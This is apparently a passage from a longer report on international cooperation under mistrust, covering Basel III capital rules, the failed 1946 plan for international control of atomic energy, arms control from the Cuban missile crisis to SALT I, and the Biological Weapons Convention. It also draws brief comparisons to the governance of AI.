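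American regulators had not yet adopted the last Basel III standards when these banks failed. In July 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the banks they covered by 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks lobbied hard against the plan. A 2024 version cut the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, and in March 2026 the regulators replaced the plan with one that would lower requirements.

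Law firms disagree about how much the combined proposals would reduce required common equity. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* puts the cut at up to 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for small ones, while Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* puts it at 2.4 per cent for the largest. Mondaq also reports one stricter change, which would make large regional banks include unrealised gains and losses on some of their bonds in their capital, with five years to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do this, but most of its losses were on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, which the change would not cover.

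On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

Other governments have been watching the United States. The United Kingdom will apply most of the remaining standards from 1 January 2027 and the rules on banks' own market-risk models a year later. It had delayed the start by a year, partly because it was unclear when other major jurisdictions would act and partly to protect its competitiveness, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026). In November 2026 the Bank of England announced plans that would together lower major banks' capital requirements by half a percentage point. This would release about £175 billion of lending capacity, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*.

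Since January 2025 the European Union has applied all of Basel III except the new rules on trading risk, which it postponed by two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a three-year adjustment to soften the effect of those rules from January 2027, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* attributes the change to concern that European banks would be at a disadvantage while other jurisdictions delayed. The adjustment also gives the Commission time to see what other jurisdictions do before it decides on a long-term approach, according to *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026). *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the American rejection of the output floor has left the EU with further difficult decisions.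 In early December the Commission was still working on its final trading-risk reforms and seemed likely to drop a planned rebate, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026).

A common standard had given governments confidence that they would not be acting alone, and American delay has weakened that confidence. The retreat so far is small compared with the original reform. For the bank in the example, Basel III raised the required equity from $1.28 billion to $4.48 billion. A cut of 4.8 per cent would lower it to about $4.26 billion, reversing roughly a fifteenth of the increase.

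## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every other country accepted international control and agreed not to build any. American officials were trying to prevent an arms race before any rival had the bomb, whereas governments agreed on stricter bank rules only after a crisis had hurt them. The talks failed within seven months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

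The first warnings came in 1944, before the bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating, arguing that secrecy would lead to an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, his appeal mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

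After Hiroshima, international control quickly became official policy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb. In December Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government had to decide what to propose to it.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for the proposal. The committee gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

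The consultants unanimously rejected their first idea, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. A country that mines uranium and produces nuclear fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 of them. Inspectors would have to know as much as the plant's operators, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Yet few good scientists would want a job that consisted mainly of looking for bad faith. And as long as countries ran their own programmes, each would suspect the others and have a reason to start secret work.

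Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do research and operate power reactors under licence, with fuel from the authority. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban, an inspector who found a national uranium refinery would have to work out what its owner intended to do with the product, but if only the authority could refine uranium, the refinery itself would be a violation. The scheme was feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so the authority would not have to control common materials such as clay or iron.

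The consultants also planned for a government seizing the authority's plants on its territory. The authority could not defend them against the host country, so it would spread them among several countries. A seizure would then warn the other host governments, which could take over the plants on their own territory.

The consultants thought that "denaturing" nuclear fuel by adding another isotope would make it unsuitable for bombs, although they admitted that a country could reverse this with enough effort. Within weeks of publication, public doubts led the government to convene a group of bomb scientists to examine the idea, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe call it highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to run more of the industry itself.

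### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making them and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

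Baruch was probably wrong to insist on removing the veto, even from the American point of view. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, which a veto could not prevent. But the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered by American allies at the United Nations, and the veto was its main protection there. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

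Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The plan had no international inspectors.

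Soviet documents show that Moscow's position shifted somewhat over the next six months, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says neither side "budged an inch." In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the lack of international control. Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Skobel'tsyn had recently warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed verification altogether, so the change may have been mainly for appearances.

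At the end of December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the plan had almost no chance of being adopted.

### Who goes first?

Both plans were meant to end with no country owning atomic bombs. They differed in what each country had to give up first, and so in which country would be vulnerable if the arrangement broke down halfway.

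| Order of steps | United States if the plan collapsed early | Soviet Union if the plan collapsed early |
|---|---|---|
| American: survey uranium, then control plants, then give up bombs | Still has its bombs and plants, and knows more about Soviet uranium | Has no bomb and has revealed part of its programme |
| Soviet: destroy bombs, then set up controls | Has no bombs and cannot tell what the Soviet Union is building | Has lost nothing and may have continued in secret |

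Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected to the order of steps in his own government's plan. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to give up its bombs first, while it was relying on them to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe. It could have built new ones, but that would have taken time.

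Going first is risky even for a state that wants an agreement. Suppose a state gains 5 from a completed agreement but loses 10 if it makes its whole concession first and the other side does nothing in return. If it thinks the other side will reciprocate with probability p, the expected value of going first is 5p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 2/3. Now suppose both sides divide their concessions into ten equal parts and take turns. If the other side cheats immediately, the first state loses only 1, so going first is worthwhile when p is above 1/6. The other side could instead wait and cheat at a more valuable step, so the parts have to stay small until the end.

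The concessions available in 1946 were hard to divide like this:

- The Soviet Union could not take back the location of a mine or laboratory once it had revealed it, and the United States might have used the information to choose targets. The fear was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.
- American knowledge was equally hard to take back. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.
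- The United States could not trade away its bombs a few at a time without revealing how few it had.

The two sides also disagreed about how much each concession was worth, so they had no agreed way to match one against another. Later inspection regimes had an easier starting point, because by then both countries had weapons to count.

### A small stockpile and a secret race

The United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946. The size of the stockpile was so secret that military planners based a war plan that month on 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. By the end of 1947 there were still only 13.

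Overconfidence about how long the US monopoly would last probably did more harm to the talks. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. His reasoning relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97 per cent of output. Other officials did not know about the effort, so they could not question his reasoning. A country that expects to lose its monopoly in four years gives up much less by sharing it than one that expects to keep it for 20. Bush and Conant had given a better estimate, but by early 1946 Truman believed Groves.

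Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team inside the American project, passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme's scientific work, helped draft requests for the technical information it needed, according to the Wilson Center's history of the spy networks. The Soviet Union also printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American history of the project. Groves had supported publishing the history to justify the project's cost and to set a limit on what people could reveal about it, and wrongly assumed it would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

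Soviet espionage reduced the value of American secrecy but also made it harder to defend sharing atomic information. Public support for international control fell when news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946. Disputes over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe further reduced the chances of an agreement, and by the middle of the year Truman had largely lost interest in one.

The United States went on testing and making bombs during the negotiations. On 1 and 25 July, weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships. Rivalry between the navy and the air force was one reason for the tests, but the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took them as evidence that American talk of disarmament was not serious. *Pravda* also asked why Baruch's plan would let the United States keep making bombs through most of the transition.

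The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Was agreement ever possible?

Many historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. Wilson Center documents show that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible, or wanted one. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

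Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either, which weakens the remark as evidence. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, or because he expected them to keep theirs, and the crash programme is consistent with both. His hostility to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil is better evidence that he would have refused, since the United States would not have accepted a plan it could not check. He did approve inspection bodies in November, but nobody found out what he would have let them see.

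Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Shane Maddock suggests in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. The record supports a milder criticism, that Baruch and his advisers had little reason to look for terms Stalin might accept. They thought they were offering as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead for decades. In 1974, Barton Bernstein held both governments responsible because neither would take the risks the other required.

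Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the talks. Agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or Stalin's death in 1945, after which, one historian has speculated, his successors might have been more accommodating. They are probably right about the full plan for international ownership, but a smaller agreement may have been possible. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs while the talks continued, which would have risked little if Groves was right about its lead. Stalin's answer would have shown more about his intentions than his reaction to Baruch did.

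### Lessons from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising how far the idea got. The United States, which had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made, formally proposed to hand it over to international control, an idea that would have sounded naive a few years earlier. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, and an organised campaign by scientists. But much of the support was shallow. Some officials backed the talks because the talks were popular, or to keep atomic policy within their own department, and gave up on them when relations with Moscow worsened.

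Secrecy and domestic politics also affected what the government proposed. Groves could win arguments by saying his opponents did not know the facts, and Truman picked Baruch largely to satisfy Congress. One of the more practical suggestions drawn from this case is to look for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for an agreement with the Soviet Union just before he retired in September 1945, when he had little to lose.

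Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome, since this was a single case and one large shock could have changed it. They put more weight on how the people involved formed their beliefs and responded to new information, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also list reasons why the case may be a poor guide to AI. States controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development, and the knowledge behind AI is more widely shared. Nuclear programmes are also easier to monitor from outside. By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the dangers of a future technology may not be visible before governments have to decide how to control it.

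## From the Cuban missile crisis to the first limits on nuclear weapons, 1962 to 1972

After the talks on international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union made no bilateral agreement on nuclear weapons for more than 16 years. Their first agreement, in June 1963, set up a telegraph line between Washington and Moscow. By May 1972 they had accepted ceilings on their long-range missiles. None of the agreements of this period let foreign inspectors onto American or Soviet territory, so the two governments had to choose limits they could check from outside or that neither had much reason to break.

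### Eleven hours for one letter

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy sent warships to stop further deliveries. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed in a letter to Kennedy that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet ships would carry no more arms there and Soviet military specialists could leave.

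A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the embassy's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Officials took more than 11 hours to translate it, send it to Washington and deliver it to the White House, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The next day the Soviet leadership broadcast a second letter on the radio to avoid another such delay, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The second letter also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy now had two different offers and no quick way to ask Khrushchev which one he meant.

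Unofficial channels were faster but less reliable. Over lunch on 26 October, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington suggested a deal much like Khrushchev's to an American television reporter, who passed it on. Kennedy's advisers thought this suggestion and Khrushchev's letter were a coordinated offer, but the Soviet officer was acting on his own.

### A line for emergencies

The idea of a direct line between the two leaders was at least four years old but had not led to an agreement. In December 1962 the United States proposed one at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and the Soviet Union accepted in April. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). It carried typed messages by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. Each government promised to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly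 to its leader. Neither needed inspectors to check compliance, because each would notice if the other stopped answering.

The agreement left leaders free to use the hotline as they liked. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, they exchanged 20 messages. The United States used the line to prevent misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. But when Israeli forces kept fighting in Syria, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure".

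Leaders can send threats over a hotline as quickly as reassurance, so it helps only if both want to avoid a war. Washington and Moscow have evidently thought theirs worth having, since they added satellite links in 1978, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008.

### Three inspections or seven?

Public pressure for a ban on nuclear tests grew out of an accident in March 1954. An American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini with about 15 megatons of force, almost twice what its designers expected, and the fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*). Talks began in 1955. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers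 carried out a record 178 tests, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

Underground tests were the main obstacle to a complete test ban. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away, but an underground explosion mainly produces a tremor that can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight countries recommended building 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, putting 10 more on ships, and inspecting the sites of some tremors that the posts could not identify. American underground tests then showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

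The United States had asked for between 12 and 20 inspections a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States eventually came down to seven, but the Soviet Union never went above three. The two governments also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, which countries inspectors should come from and which tremors would justify a visit.

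The number of unexplained tremors mattered as much as the number of inspections. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. If better instruments showed that 80 of the tremors were earthquakes, three inspections among the other 20 would have a 60 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first.

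This is why Kennedy also argued about where to put unmanned seismic stations. The Soviet Union had suggested three sites, all outside its most earthquake-prone regions. Stations there would have helped detect tremors, but Kennedy doubted they would help much in identifying which were earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the stations. He would not raise the number of inspections, and by July he had ruled out even one because he thought inspectors would be spies. He compared American assurances to those of a cat that promised to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

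The Soviet Union had rejected Western proposals in 1961 and 1962 for a ban that left out underground tests. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed one himself. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished within 10 days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It forbids underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, because both sides thought they could detect tests in the three banned environments with their existing instruments.

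The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support by promising a large programme of underground tests. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Some tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the two governments avoided publicly criticising each other over possible violations, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

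The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. Kimball and Boese think this success weakened public pressure for further arms control, because the most visible part of the arms race had disappeared. A partial agreement may therefore make a fuller one harder to reach. But in 1963 the alternative to a partial ban was probably no ban, since the two governments had failed for eight years to agree on a complete one.

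### Nine nuclear states, not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. China became the fifth in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two groups. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

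The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body in Vienna, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian use. Its inspectors at first focused on the material and plants that governments declared, so a country could hide a separate programme, as Iraq did until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and does not require inspections of the five nuclear powers. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

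In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and then joined.

Nine is far below Kennedy's forecast, but the treaty does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, and he may have been too pessimistic. American military protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and building one was expensive. The treaty probably helped by giving countries that did not build a bomb some evidence that their neighbours were not building one either. In a trust dilemma, that evidence can be enough to keep a country from racing.

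### Accidents and near-collisions

Two agreements from the early 1970s limited no weapons at all. The first, signed on 30 September 1971, was about nuclear accidents. The text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each country promised to tell the other immediately if:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war
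- its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or something interfered with those systems, in a way that could create such a risk.

The United States and the Soviet Union also each promised to announce in advance any launch of a missile that would fly beyond its own territory toward the other. They would send urgent messages over the hotline.

The accidents agreement has no way to check compliance. Each country decides what safeguards its own weapons need and, in practice, whether an incident is serious enough to report. A government has a strong reason to report an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack, but much less reason to report one that its rival cannot see. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in 2026 may have the same problem.

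The second agreement covered ships and aircraft. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and each side's aircraft made threatening passes over the other's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 requires ships spying on the other fleet to keep a safe distance. It also forbids staging mock attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft or dropping dangerous objects near them, according to FAS. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

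The navies checked compliance themselves, since a ship's crew could see when a rival had nearly rammed it. They sent complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that when his side raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

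*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain, and that the Soviet Union might treat a postponement as a breach of the agreement. The meeting went ahead with less socialising than usual, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

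The Incidents at Sea agreement excludes encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it, according to *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies also never agreed on whether to set a minimum distance between ships. They were still holding reviews in May 2021, in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

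### What satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces the text, including the limits on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures for land-based missiles.

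| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country had to dismantle one older launcher for every submarine launcher it added above its starting level. The combined totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number partly because the agreement left out bombers, in which it was ahead, and partly because its missiles carried more warheads.

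Launchers were convenient to limit because satellites could count them. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build and cannot move. A missile submarine takes years to build and comes from one of a few known shipyards. Even a satellite that passed over only occasionally could photograph the work before it was finished, and American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960.

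Under Article V of the agreement, each country would use its own national technical means, in practice mainly satellites, radars and listening posts, to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it. The two governments had accepted in a treaty that each could spy on the other from space. They took disputes to the joint Standing Consultative Commission.

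A dispute over Soviet silos showed both the strength and the limits of this system. In 1973 American satellites detected the construction of new silos of an unusual design, which might have been a violation, but could not immediately show what they were for. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres, and the American government accepted this in 1977 after further observation. Critics still counted the silos among the alleged violations, as the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* does.

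Missiles on trucks or trains would also have been hard to count by satellite. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles but dropped the proposal to get an agreement. It said it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

### More warheads on the same launchers

The largest gap in the Interim Agreement was that it did not limit warheads. Both countries were developing missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to different targets. Satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads were inside the missile's nose.

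By the late 1970s the United States had fitted 550 of its land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 of its submarine missiles with about ten each. Those 1,046 missiles then carried about 6,600 warheads, without any new launchers. American officials estimated that the country's long-range forces, including bombers, had about 5,700 warheads in 1972 and 9,200 in 1979. Their estimates for the Soviet Union rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000.

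Both sides proposed limits on multiple warheads in 1970. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such missiles, proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed tests. This would have let it catch up, and the ban would have been hard to verify. A ban on flight tests alone might have worked, because radars and listening posts could observe tests from a distance, but the United States was ahead and did not want to stop testing.

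The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited defences against missiles. Each country could have two sites with 100 launchers at each, according to *SALT Treaties*, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. Limiting defences can make people safer because a defence gives the other side a reason to build more weapons. Suppose a country thinks it needs 200 warheads to get through to deter an attack. If its rival builds a defence that can stop half of them, it will want 400. The rival may then want a bigger defence, and both will have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

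The large radars that a national defence needed took years to build, so each side could check compliance with this treaty by satellite too. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely and remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. American officials had justified putting multiple warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty limited those defences, which made the justification much weaker, but the programme continued and the number of warheads kept growing.

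### Why the two governments were ready

Fear after the Cuban crisis explains the agreements of 1963 better than it explains SALT. The Soviet Union accepted a hotline within months, and Khrushchev told Kennedy that the end of the crisis had made a test ban easier. But the crisis did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up, and in June 1967 Kosygin rejected Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences.

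Limits on missiles became possible when US and Soviet forces were roughly equal. The United States had not added any launchers since 1967, while Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007). A freeze in 1946 would have left the United States with a nuclear monopoly. By 1972 the Soviet Union could agree to a freeze without being left with a weaker force, and the United States could no longer expect to stay far ahead.

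Cost mattered most for missile defence. In August 1969 the US Senate split evenly over the American system, which survived only because the vice-president broke the tie. Officials who doubted that Congress would keep paying for defences had good reason to trade them for limits on Soviet weapons.

China's role is harder to judge. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and in February 1972 Nixon visited Beijing. Soviet leaders then had more reason to keep on good terms with Washington, which may be why they went ahead with the May summit even though Nixon had just ordered harbours mined in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

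Scientists from both sides had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. In September 1962 a conference in London discussed sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors without foreign staff. In his December letter, Khrushchev described the idea as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy replied that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. Here the meetings produced a useful idea but also a misunderstanding about who had agreed to it.

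Scientists may have had more influence on missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists helped to persuade Soviet colleagues, and through them Soviet leaders, that defences would fuel the arms race. Kosygin initially saw nothing wrong with defending his own people, but the Soviet position changed. The cost of a national system and doubts about whether it would work are also plausible reasons for the change.

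### Did the treaties only record what both sides wanted?

A sceptic can say that neither country gave up anything it valued. Both could still test nuclear weapons underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted other countries much more than it restricted them. SALT limited launchers when the United States wanted more warheads rather than more launchers. American officials admitted in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that they had no plans for more land-based launchers, and that the Soviet Union might have had none either.

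The same officials replied that the Soviet Union now could not add any for five years without breaking the agreement. This was probably worth something, because the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles and building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At eight a year, it would have built 40 more submarines in five years, which would have carried 480 missiles even with only 12 launchers each, as on its newest class. The agreement allowed it to add 210 submarine missiles, and only in exchange for older ones. Soviet leaders might have slowed down anyway, but American planners could not have known that and would have had to prepare for the higher number.

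The objection also holds only if states that both want restraint will achieve it without an agreement. In a trust dilemma they may race anyway, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. A treaty whose compliance both sides can check by satellite may raise that confidence enough to matter, even if it requires nothing that either side did not already want.

The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of a government stopping something it was already doing. The United States had planned up to 12 missile defence sites and begun building two, in North Dakota and Montana. The treaty allowed only one site for protecting missile silos, so the United States abandoned the one in Montana.

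## A treaty without inspection and a treaty with it: biological weapons and medium-range missiles

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no means of checking compliance. Satellites could check the missile limits agreed a month later, but they cannot show whether a laboratory is growing anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb. In 1987 the Americans and the Soviets banned a class of medium-range missiles, and this time they sent inspectors to watch each other destroy them.

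### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unpredictable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up little by signing a treaty it could not verify.

The convention took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on what its owner means to do with it. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

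The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades, as Infection Control Today summarises. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He also wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really ended the American programme. Inspections would have given the United States a way to prove that he had, though the Soviet military might have wanted the weapons anyway.

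### How scientists traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

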